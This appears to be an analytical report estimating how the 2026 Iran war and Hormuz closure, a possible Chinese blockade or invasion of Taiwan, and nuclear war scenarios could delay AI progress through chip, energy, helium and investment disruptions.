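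A two-week ceasefire in April did little to restore shipping, and the US Navy soon began a blockade of its own. In mid-June, after 107 days of war, Pakistan announced a deal to reopen the strait, according to Axios' *U.S. and Iran reach deal to extend ceasefire and open strait* (2026). Twenty-five commercial ships crossed on June 18, the highest count in two months according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026), though about 120 a day crossed before the war. Oil fell below $70 a barrel in early July because traders largely thought the war was over, Fortune (2026) reports.

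The deal held for about three weeks. On July 8 the United States struck 80 targets in Iran and Trump declared the ceasefire over. A week later the US military reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026). S&P Global's *US-Iran war six months on* (2026) reports that ship crossings in late August were still more than 80% below their pre-war level.

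The fighting then got worse. One benchmark oil price reached $114 a barrel in September after the United States struck Iranian tankers, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026). International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Talks Are Still at a Stalemate* (2026) reports that a maritime monitoring center counted at least 12 attacks in one week around the start of October, a record.

Even so, tankers in the Gulf loaded more than 80% of the pre-war volume of oil in November, and oil cost about $93 a barrel on December 4, according to AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026). Iran was still attacking tankers. The recovery in oil may not extend to LNG, because full repairs to Qatar's gas plants will take years.

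### What Epoch AI expected in April

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published two days after the April ceasefire, examined how AI would be affected if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It focused on chips and data centers because the war was much less likely to disrupt AI's other inputs, such as labor and data. The table shows its ratings.

| Part of the AI supply chain | Threat | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
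|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the United States | Energy costs | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy costs | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, more cautious investors | High | Medium to high |

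Epoch AI concluded that even a long closure probably wouldn't affect the AI industry much unless the war escalated dramatically. The strait stayed mostly closed for months, which provided a reasonable test of that forecast.

### Gas for the chip factories

The closure disrupted about 20% of the world's LNG supply, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. American gas prices stayed stable because US export terminals were already at capacity and could not send more gas abroad.

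Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get about 30–40% of their electricity from gas. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, control nearly 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). South Korean shares fell almost 20% when the war broke out. But South Korea bought only about 20% of its LNG from the Middle East in 2025. Losing all of it would remove the fuel for roughly 6–8% of the country's electricity, if power stations lost the same share of their gas as other users.

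Higher electricity prices are a minor problem for a chip factory. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that this cost around $3 billion, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If 3% of that $10,000 goes on electricity, the electricity for each chip costs about $300. A tenfold rise in power prices would add $2,700, about 7% of the selling price, which Nvidia could easily pay out of its $30,000 gross profit on the chip.

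Power prices would therefore have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that a year-long closure could almost quadruple Europe's gas price from its pre-war level.

Rationing is a bigger danger than high prices, because a factory can't buy electricity that the grid doesn't have. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chipmakers. Taiwan's government said a "major" LNG producer had assured it of enough gas. Both governments have strong reasons to protect their most valuable factories, but in a severe shortage they would also have to keep homes and hospitals running.

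### Helium and other materials

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and to keep unwanted gases away from them, and nothing can fully replace it. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. In March, Iranian attacks damaged Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, and a major supplier said it could no longer fulfill its contracts, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). Manara Magazine (2026) reports that helium prices doubled. Qatar extracts its helium from natural gas, so slow repairs to the gas plants will probably limit helium production as well.

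The "$650 billion problem" in a *Fortune* headline about the helium shortage refers to the size of the AI build-out that needs the gas (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI economy runs on helium*), which is very different from the likely loss.

By one estimate, chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappears, the remaining 67% is still more than they need, and they can get enough by outbidding other users, such as hospitals with MRI scanners and makers of optical fiber. The supply would be large enough even if chipmakers' needs doubled, though other users would then be very short. AI chips and their memory are only part of the industry's output and are among its most profitable products, so a shortage should affect them last.

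Chipmakers also had time to find other suppliers. The helium market was in surplus in 2025, and the rating agency Moody's pointed to stored helium, long-term contracts and recycling as further buffers. South Korea said in the spring that its reserves would last through June, while Samsung and SK Hynix were arranging supplies from the United States, which also produces about a third of the world's helium. The closure outlasted those reserves, so Korean chipmakers have presumably depended much more on American helium and recycling since then.

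The war also disrupted supplies of bromine and sulfuric acid, which Manara Magazine describes as crucial to making chips. Epoch AI did not examine either and warned that it might have missed something important. Governments could easily miss such materials too. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, points out that most national AI policies focus on things like data, models, computing power and energy. Running out of one cheap chemical can stop a production line just as running out of helium can, and outsiders know little about how much of each chemical chipmakers keep in stock.

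### Electricity for data centers

Higher energy prices were never likely to shut down existing data centers. In a year, an Nvidia H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity at American prices and can earn more than $15,000 in rent. Its owner would lose money by switching it off even if the electricity cost several times as much.

Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more at risk. Epoch AI thought a 10–20% increase in total costs could kill some projects, particularly at smaller cloud companies with weak finances.

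By Goldman's figures, running costs are only about 7% of the revenue that a data center needs for a 15% return. If all of the running cost were electricity and its price rose 70%, as gas prices did, the required revenue would rise by about 5%. Where electricity costs twice as much to begin with, the increase would be closer to 10%. So the spring's gas prices could have ended the weakest projects, but most should have survived.

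Demand for AI probably kept companies from cancelling some European and Asian sites. By May, H100 rental prices had risen 30%, which added at least $4,500 a year in revenue per chip, more than four times what it costs to power the chip in the United States. Companies that did cancel a site could have put the chips in the United States instead, if they found a site there with enough power.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

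Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers in the Gulf, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) according to Small Wars Journal. The attacks on Amazon interrupted some of its services. These were ordinary cloud sites rather than AI data centers, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI. Its planned capacity is more than one gigawatt at first and five eventually.

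Losing such a site would be very expensive for its owners but would barely affect the world's supply of compute. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, partly because its economies are small and electricity in the UAE costs more than in the United States. If the Gulf did reach 10% and lost everything, growth elsewhere would replace the loss in about a month and a half, assuming installed compute grows 2.3-fold a year.

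Lost investment could do more damage than the missiles, because companies may avoid the region long after the fighting ends. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the attacks were meant to scare investors away and failed, because the Gulf's basic advantages haven't changed. It cites the plans of Humain, a Saudi AI company, for 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. But that target is weak evidence that investors haven't been scared away, because most of the money for it has yet to be spent.

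### Gulf money

Epoch AI considered lost investment the most important direct threat. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and reported Gulf investments in AI total about $300 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East, and he decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations.

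Gulf money matters less to the build-out as a whole. It comes to tens of billions of dollars a year. If it were $50 billion, losing all of it would equal about 5% of what the nine big cloud companies expect to spend in 2026. The loss would hurt developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic more, because they depend on outside investors.

The Gulf's oil income fell sharply in the spring. About 20 million barrels a day had gone through the strait before the war, and in April Saudi Arabia and the UAE were exporting a little over 5 million a day through pipelines that avoid it. Income seems to have recovered since. Oil cost about $90 a barrel in late August, up 25% from before the war, which implies a prewar price of roughly $72. At 80% of the prewar volume and $93 a barrel, Gulf producers together would earn about as much from oil as they did before.

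Individual countries differ widely from that average. Qatar earns much of its income from gas, and damage to its plants has reduced how much it can sell. Governments under attack may also keep more money at home for defense and repairs. In March, the UAE and Saudi Arabia both said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies, but that was only two weeks into the war.

The AI industry has meanwhile become more dependent on outside money. In April, Epoch AI could cite the cloud companies' enormous cash flows and the global bond market as sources of funding. By the autumn, the largest companies were spending more than their operating cash flow and borrowing heavily. Gulf funds are only one group of possible lenders, but if investors were nervous, replacing those funds would be harder than it seemed in the spring.

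### AI progress through the autumn

AI development continued rapidly. In November the time horizon was still growing much faster than its long-run trend, and xAI's Colossus 2 site had expanded beyond the size planned for July. OpenAI paused training twice because of safety problems, not shortages.

New models are weak evidence about the war's effects, because developers trained them largely on chips made before the war or early in it. Effects on data centers would take even longer to appear, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. If a company dropped a planned site in the spring of 2026, the loss in computing capacity would not appear until 2028.

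In October, TrendForce raised its forecasts of the big cloud companies' spending in 2026 and 2027. That rules out a general collapse in investment, but the forecasts might have been even higher without the war. AI companies' revenue was growing so fast that it could easily have hidden a moderate loss of investment.

If a war causes a shortage of gas or chemicals that pushes up the price of memory, companies spend more for the same number of chips, and spending forecasts rise. Most of the rise in memory prices probably has nothing to do with the Iran war, since AI demand already exceeded what factories could produce. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the war added.

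The best evidence is the computing power of the chips sold, which usually grows 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 26% a quarter. A sudden 20% loss of output would have cancelled almost a whole quarter's growth, but Epoch AI's sales data show only faint signs of a slowdown.

A smaller loss of chip production could have gone unnoticed. If the war had cut AI chip production by 5% from March through November, installed compute would now be about ten days behind schedule. A 20% cut would have put it about six weeks behind. The direct delay so far is therefore probably between zero and a few weeks, and Epoch AI's forecast about the chip factories looks right. It is too early to judge its warnings about data centers and Gulf investment.

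### What a longer closure could change

The war may go on for a long time. In August, the strategist Dan Alamariu called the situation "managed disruption" and thought it could last deep into 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Enough oil was getting out that neither side felt much pressure to settle.

Chipmakers can handle a long, steady disruption more easily than a sudden one because they have time to sign new helium contracts and install more recycling equipment, while Taiwan and South Korea look for gas elsewhere. American companies can also build more gas export terminals, though this takes years and would make American gas prices more sensitive to shortages abroad.

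These preparations might not be enough in a sudden escalation. If lost gas supplies forced Taiwan to shut its advanced chip factories for a month, AI progress would be delayed by two or three weeks, based on the earlier estimate that each year without new chips causes a seven-month delay. Profit margins wouldn't help then, just as they wouldn't if a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories.

The world also has smaller oil reserves to draw on in the next supply disruption. By July, countries had used up nearly a billion barrels. The IEA, which coordinates emergency oil stocks, had organized only the sixth joint release in its history. AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) reports that the US strategic reserve was down to 270.5 million barrels by late November, its lowest level since 1982. It also quotes analysts who saw a growing risk of attacks on Saudi Arabia's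 East-West pipeline, the country's main route around the strait.

AI data centers use hardly any oil, but expensive oil could still reduce investment in AI. If oil prices rose far enough to cause a recession or keep interest rates high, cloud companies would find it harder to borrow, and customers might spend less on AI. The International Monetary Fund has warned that the war threatens financial stability. The war seems to have delayed AI by a few weeks at most so far, but a severe investment crash could delay it by six months to a little over a year.

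## A war over Taiwan

While the Iran war threatened the fuel and gases that chip factories need, a war over Taiwan would threaten the factories themselves. China regards the self-governing island as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Nearly all leading AI chips are made there, so a war could reduce the supply of new chips far more than an earthquake or a closed strait in the Gulf. The chips already running in American data centers would probably survive, and the length of the delay to AI progress would depend partly on how long developers could rely on them.

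### Taiwan's share of the chip supply

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (processors, not memory) and 31% of the capacity for less advanced ones. AI depends on Taiwan more heavily than the 62% suggests, because most of the remaining advanced capacity belongs to Samsung and Intel, which make few of the leading AI chips.

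A processor is also useless for AI until a factory mounts it beside its memory on a base with very fine wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, may be even more concentrated in Taiwan than chipmaking, though no reliable public figure exists for late 2026. In 2025, TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and planned to start production in early 2028.

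After packaging, chips still need circuit boards, cooling systems and server racks. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. TSMC also makes OpenAI's first chip of its own, Jalapeño.

New plants abroad have so far reduced this dependence only slightly. TSMC's first Arizona fab has been producing advanced chips since late 2024, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* says it would take a long time for the site to replace Taiwan because of problems with training, permits and suppliers. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants will make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of labor and water. Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan’s global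 AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that David Feith, a former White House official, also expects permits to be an obstacle and calls Taiwan's role irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Even if every project stays on schedule, Taiwan will remain dominant for years. In 2024, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that Taiwan would still have 47% of the most advanced capacity in 2032.

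TSMC's working fab in Japan makes older types of chip. South Korea matters more, because Samsung makes advanced processors there and the country supplies most of the memory for AI chips. But both countries would be close to the fighting. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut South Korea's economic output by 23% and Japan's by almost 15% in the first year.

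American plants would also have problems. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), they get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Even a small share can matter, because much can depend on one cheap input, as the Gulf's helium has already shown.

### How production would stop

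China could blockade Taiwan without landing any troops. It might begin by requiring every ship to stop for a Chinese customs inspection. A full blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting finished chips and importing materials. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and stores only about two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, so electricity rationing could start quickly. The fabs would be undamaged, but if they had stood idle, Bloomberg Economics thinks it could take months to restart exports.

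An invasion could also stop chip production without destroying the fabs. China would probably begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and might cut undersea cables. Fabs need steady power and water, and their engineers may refuse to work during a siege. Foreign suppliers would leave. ASML keeps teams of engineers at TSMC's sites, and its lithography machines can't run for long without the company's parts, software and repairs. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could disable the machines remotely.

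Chip production after the war would depend on who won. If Taiwan held out, the engineers could return and production could resume after some months. If China took the island, the United States and its allies would almost certainly stop selling it equipment, chemicals and design software for the fabs. The staff might have fled, or might refuse to cooperate. China would then own fabs that it couldn't operate properly, and the rest of the world would lose as many chips as if the fabs had been bombed.

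The fabs might not survive a war. Even accurate missiles could damage them, because many military targets in Taiwan are near factories. American strategists have also discussed sabotaging the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands, or evacuating the most valuable engineers by sea. The industry would need several years to recover from losing its machines, and new machines would produce far fewer working chips without the people who know how to run them.

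Bloomberg Economics assumes in its war scenario that production of advanced electronics outside China falls 75%, compared with 60% in a blockade. The war figure includes the effects of Chinese export bans and disrupted shipping. World output in this scenario falls by 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion, in the first year. For simplicity, Bloomberg Economics models both scenarios as lasting a year, although it expects a war to last a few months and a blockade to end well within a year.

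Such a large economic loss would probably also cause an investment crash. The crash might not slow AI much further in the first year, because there would be few chips for companies to buy, whatever their budgets. It would do more harm later, when new fabs needed funding.

### How long rebuilding would take

Published estimates of how long recovery would take range from less than two years to more than a decade. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The most pessimistic, a 2022 estimate that still comes up in discussions of AI timelines, is that global chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The argument is that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, that toolmakers would take years to supply the machines, and that engineers elsewhere would have to rediscover much of what TSMC knows.

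The first half of that claim is more plausible than it sounds if "production" means the area of silicon used. According to the industry association SEMI, factories used about a third as much silicon by area in 2001–2003 as in 2022. Bloomberg's war scenario, in which output falls by 65–75%, would bring production close to the 2001–2003 level for a year.

But the claim fails for computing power, which matters more for AI than wafer area does. A wafer from a modern fab holds hundreds of times as many transistors as one from 2002. After a war, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab would still have the expertise to make such wafers. To push computing power back to the early 2000s, a war would have to shut down nearly every advanced fab in the world, not just Taiwan's.

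Fifteen years also looks too long. TSMC took about three and a half years to get from groundbreaking to production in Arizona, though experienced Taiwanese engineers helped. Replacing the lithography machines could take about as long. ASML has been delivering roughly 50 of its most advanced machines a year and had delivered around 300 by the end of 2025. If half of those are in Taiwan, replacing them would take three years of its entire output. Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, because the big cloud companies now plan to spend more than a trillion dollars a year.

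The strongest reason to expect a long recovery is that TSMC's engineers would be hard to replace. TSMC's advantage lies largely in its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and this depends on thousands of people who have solved similar problems before. Four or five years seems a reasonable guess for replacing most of Taiwan's advanced output if most of these engineers escaped, but it could take considerably longer if they didn't.

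Samsung and Intel could help sooner, but chips designed for TSMC's process can't be made in another company's fab. Nvidia would need to redesign its chips, which takes a year or more. Samsung and Intel also rely on some Taiwanese materials.

### How far existing chips could stretch

Training runs could keep growing for a while even if no new chips arrived, because each one uses so little of the world's stock, about 2.5% by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. A run that used the whole stock would be 1/0.025 = 40 times as large. If runs kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, they would reach that size after

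ln(40) / ln(4.5) ≈ 2.5 years

Newer data suggest that the share is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. At the same pace, there would have been roughly 28 million by mid-2026. Nesov's guess for the largest run of 2026 implies that it occupied 200,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 0.7% to 1.5% of the stock, depending on the numerical precision used in training. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July, used a similar share of the mid-2025 stock.

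The lower share raises the theoretical room for growth from 40-fold to between 65- and 135-fold, but growth is so fast that the time needed to use up that room only increases to between 2.6 and 3.5 years.

Chips that have been sold but not yet installed would also provide a small reserve. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so around four million were still in transit or waiting to be installed. A similar backlog would let installed compute grow by about a quarter after exports stopped, which is roughly three months of normal growth.

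No developer could use all the world's chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of them at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. The rest are used for things like recommending videos, serving smaller companies' models and running cloud customers' software. Much of this earns money, which AI developers need even when there are no chips to buy. OpenAI used about half of its own compute in 2025 to serve its users.

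A more realistic calculation considers a single company. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, it will have almost seven million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A training run on half of these could be about 16 times as large as Nesov's guess for 2026, which is nearly two years of growth at the usual pace. But that would leave OpenAI no compute for experiments, which would slow algorithmic progress. If it used only half of its research compute for the run, it would gain about a year and a half of growth.

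Chips also break. In the 54 days of Llama 3.1 training that Meta described, faulty chips or memory interrupted the run around 200 times on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. If each fault had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its chips a year. Technicians can fix many such faults, but in a long war they would have to take spare parts from other machines.

Finally, the chips are spread over many sites. Linking sites for one training run works best when one company owns them and they have fast connections. Rival cloud companies with different kinds of chips would find it much harder to combine them.

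### The delay in each case

The table below applies the earlier growth rates to different losses, assuming that installed compute normally grows 2.3-fold a year, algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and no chips wear out.

| What happens to the supply of new AI chips | Installed compute falls behind by | Effective compute falls behind by |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year blockade removes 60% | 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
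| No new AI chips for a year | 12 months | 5 to 7 months |
| Five years without Taiwan's 62%, while other fabs expand on schedule | 14 months | 6 months |
| Five years without Taiwan's 62%, and other fabs never exceed their current output | 4 years | 21 months |

The second row is probably closer to a real blockade than the first, because so few AI chips come from outside Taiwan. But AI companies can outbid phone makers for whatever chips remain.

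The last two rows differ so much because they make different assumptions about fabs outside Taiwan. If those fabs keep expanding at their usual rate, the world loses a fixed fraction of a rapidly growing supply of new chips, and the delay is modest. If the loss of Taiwanese parts and the rush for lithography machines prevent any expansion, the world's compute barely doubles in five years instead of growing 64-fold. The outcome would probably fall between these extremes, with little growth in the first two or three years and a rapid catch-up afterwards.

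A long shortage would also slow the discovery of new algorithms. In the extreme case where algorithmic progress depends on compute continuing to grow, the delay in the last row would rise from 21 months toward four years. AI researchers that make good use of a fixed stock of chips would shorten the delay.

### Whether a war would come before transformative AI

In many AI scenarios, China attacks Taiwan only because it is losing the AI race. Some forecasters object that China has wanted the island since long before language models existed, so a war could easily start for other reasons and interrupt AI development partway through. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China is considering banning its companies from using foreign factories to make advanced chips, which would make little sense if it mainly wanted Taiwan for TSMC.

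For years, American planners focused on 2027, because President Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready by then to take Taiwan. US officials now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Purges have left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. China also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term.

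ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, was less worried in March and doubted that China would attack in 2028 or perhaps even 2029. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, also argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war. China also has a reason not to attack, because it depends on the chip industry that a war would wreck. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, suggest that ASML's machines may do more to deter a war than aircraft carriers. This deterrent will weaken if China learns to do without Taiwanese chips.

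Forecasting sites give higher odds of an invasion than this commentary might suggest. Metaculus opened the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) in May 2022, and 886 people had answered it by November 2025. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses the same definition, which requires at least 1,000 Chinese troops on Taiwan with the aim of ruling the main island.

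| Event | Date of forecast | Where | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion by 2028 | November 2025 | Metaculus | 10% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | May 2026 | Manifold | 32% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | November 2025 | Metaculus | 13% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | November 2025 | Metaculus | 40% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | November 2025 | Metaculus | 70% |

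Manifold's 32% works out to about 10% a year, which seems high compared with the American assessment published months later. A commenter on Manifold cites a higher estimate from 2025, in which the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030. Sentinel's professional forecasters disagreed widely, with individual answers ranging from 20% to 70%.

The blockade numbers are the most surprising. They come from only 90 people, and Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely because it could escalate into war without winning China the island. Some of the 90 may have been thinking of partial blockades. Bloomberg Economics considers rising tension short of a crisis the most likely path over the next five years, which would barely affect the chip supply.

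If the danger lies mostly in 2028 and later, AI could be very capable before any war begins. At the current pace, by about 2028 leading models would complete software tasks that take a person a year. A war in 2029 would delay whatever AI still couldn't do, which might be robotics and the harder kinds of research rather than programming. The risk matters more for people who expect transformative AI in the 2030s, since both the 32% and the 40% cover years before they expect it to arrive. The 2023 forecast of derailment, which had a later deadline, put the chance of derailment by war at 30%.

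### What would happen to the American lead

A war would hurt both the United States and China, and it isn't obvious which would lose more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is its much larger stock of advanced chips, since Chinese models are already close on benchmarks. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would slow the growth of that stock. If Chinese fabs kept working, China could slowly catch up.

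China would start from far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even if the United States received no new chips, China would have to multiply its stock sevenfold to catch up. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that could fall to about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. American companies would therefore stay ahead in new chips even with only a tenth of Nvidia's current supply.

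China also relies on foreign chips more than its domestic chip production suggests. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a war would presumably end most smuggling. Epoch AI also finds that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy.

A war in the next few years would probably slow both countries and leave the United States ahead. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the risk for the United States grows if China stops relying on Taiwan's chips before the United States does. A negotiated end to a blockade might also help China more than a conquest would. An American government could agree to loosen export controls to restore the chip supply, and China would gain access to working fabs instead of ruined ones.

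### Whether military research would speed AI up

Governments at war spend freely on technology, and the Second World War brought radar and nuclear weapons much sooner than peacetime budgets would have. Some people think a war over Taiwan could do the same for AI, though it would also damage the chip supply. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance that a war would bring AI sooner, taking both effects into account, at 18%. Only about 15 people had traded, and the market pays out only if there is a war. The result would also depend mainly on whether forecasts of AI's arrival moved, which is not quite the same as whether AI came sooner.

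The low number is reasonable because money is the only resource that leading AI developers would have in excess, and military budgets can't buy chips that nobody is making. The weapons that armies would need most urgently, such as drones that find their own targets, run on small models and would add little to frontier research.

A government could do more by taking chips away from other uses. A national project that combined the five developers with the most compute might have 40% of the world's AI compute, about three and a half times as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With a single order, the government could raise the leading share by as much as about three years of growth would at the 1.5-fold yearly rate that Dean expected for the leading company.

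Combining rival laboratories' code, staff and data centers might cancel out the delay from a short blockade, but it would take months and work only once. Secrecy rules could exclude many foreign researchers. The project would also be an obvious target for sabotage or cyberattack, and China might try to destroy data centers that it considered part of the American war effort. Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

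## Nuclear war

A war over Taiwan would set two nuclear powers against each other. If they used nuclear weapons, the war could destroy data centers, chip factories and power grids in several countries, and kill many of the people who know how to rebuild them.

The delay to AI would depend heavily on the size of the war. A single nuclear explosion might slow AI progress less than an investment crash would. An exchange of thousands of warheads could delay it by five years or several generations, depending on how quickly the survivors recovered.

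### How likely a nuclear war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' figure is about 0.25% a year, or 1.3% over five years, and the superforecasters' is a fifth of that.

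For comparison, the 2023 derailment forecast put the chance of a global war by 2043 at 10%, or about 0.5% a year, though this includes non-nuclear wars.

Smaller attacks must be more likely than wars that kill 10 million people, but recent estimates are scarce. Williams and colleagues list two old ones. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but their estimate implied an 80% chance of that, so the lack of an attack is weak evidence about whether they were too worried.

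The most recent warning came in October 2026, when a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* announced that famine after a nuclear war carries a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's figures to a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median expert on nuclear risk there gave a 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave about 1.8%.

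All these forecasts predate the Iran war. In 2024, the median expert thought Iran had a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, which would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half. The same experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and expected it to roughly double the risk, from 5% to about 10%. An invasion would then come first in about half of the cases where a nuclear catastrophe happens (25% of 10% is 2.5%, half of the overall 5%). Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but the risks of nuclear war and of losing Taiwan's chips clearly aren't independent.

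The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue shows the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The clock stood at 90 seconds in January 2023, according to the editorial *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (2023). It records the opinion of a panel that also considers other dangers, such as climate change, so it can't be converted into a probability.

### A single explosion

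The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes that researchers study wars of four sizes, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. A single warhead would cause a human catastrophe but have little direct effect on AI. Even a direct hit on Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, would destroy less than 5% of the world's AI compute, and normal growth would replace the loss in about three weeks.

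A strike on the chip supply chain would be much worse. If one warhead destroyed the advanced fabs in Tainan, effective compute would fall at least five months behind, as it would after an equally destructive earthquake. Radioactive contamination could also keep engineers from salvaging the machines. ASML assembles its lithography machines at its main site, about 35 kilometers from a Dutch air base widely believed to hold American nuclear bombs.

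But if the weapon hit neither, investors' fear would probably slow AI progress more than the explosion would. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so investors have no experience of one. An attack could well set off a severe investment crash and delay AI by up to a year or so.

### One weapon above the atmosphere

A single weapon could affect far more data centers if it exploded in space. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules tens of kilometers above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense radio pulse that lasts less than a millionth of a second. This electromagnetic pulse (EMP) reaches everything within sight of the explosion. From a height of 400 kilometers, it would reach about 2,200 kilometers in every direction, enough to cover most of the United States.

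Cables pick up the pulse and carry it into the equipment they connect to. Over the next seconds and minutes, a slower disturbance drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does. In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out a few hundred street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

Experts disagree about how badly an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) would damage a modern grid. A commission that advised the US Congress warned of blackouts long enough to threaten the country's survival. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that an EMP could black out several states but would destroy few large transformers.

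Inside a data center, the metal racks would partly protect the AI chips. Power supplies, network equipment and cooling controls look more vulnerable because they have more cables attached. Operators could replace many of these parts faster than the chips, if suppliers still had power. But there seem to be no public tests of a whole AI data center, so any estimate of the share of chips that would survive is a guess.

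If most of the chips survived but the whole American grid stayed down for a year, American developers would lose roughly a year. A blackout of a few weeks would delay them by little more than a few weeks. In either case, the attack would probably lead to a larger war.

### A war between India and Pakistan

Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, model a war in which India and Pakistan each fire 85 warheads at the other's cities. Each warhead yields 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The study first maps the factories within the areas that would burn. It then adds the output lost at other factories because their suppliers are gone, using a relationship fitted to seven historical disasters. India's industrial output falls by about 5% and Pakistan's by about 22%.

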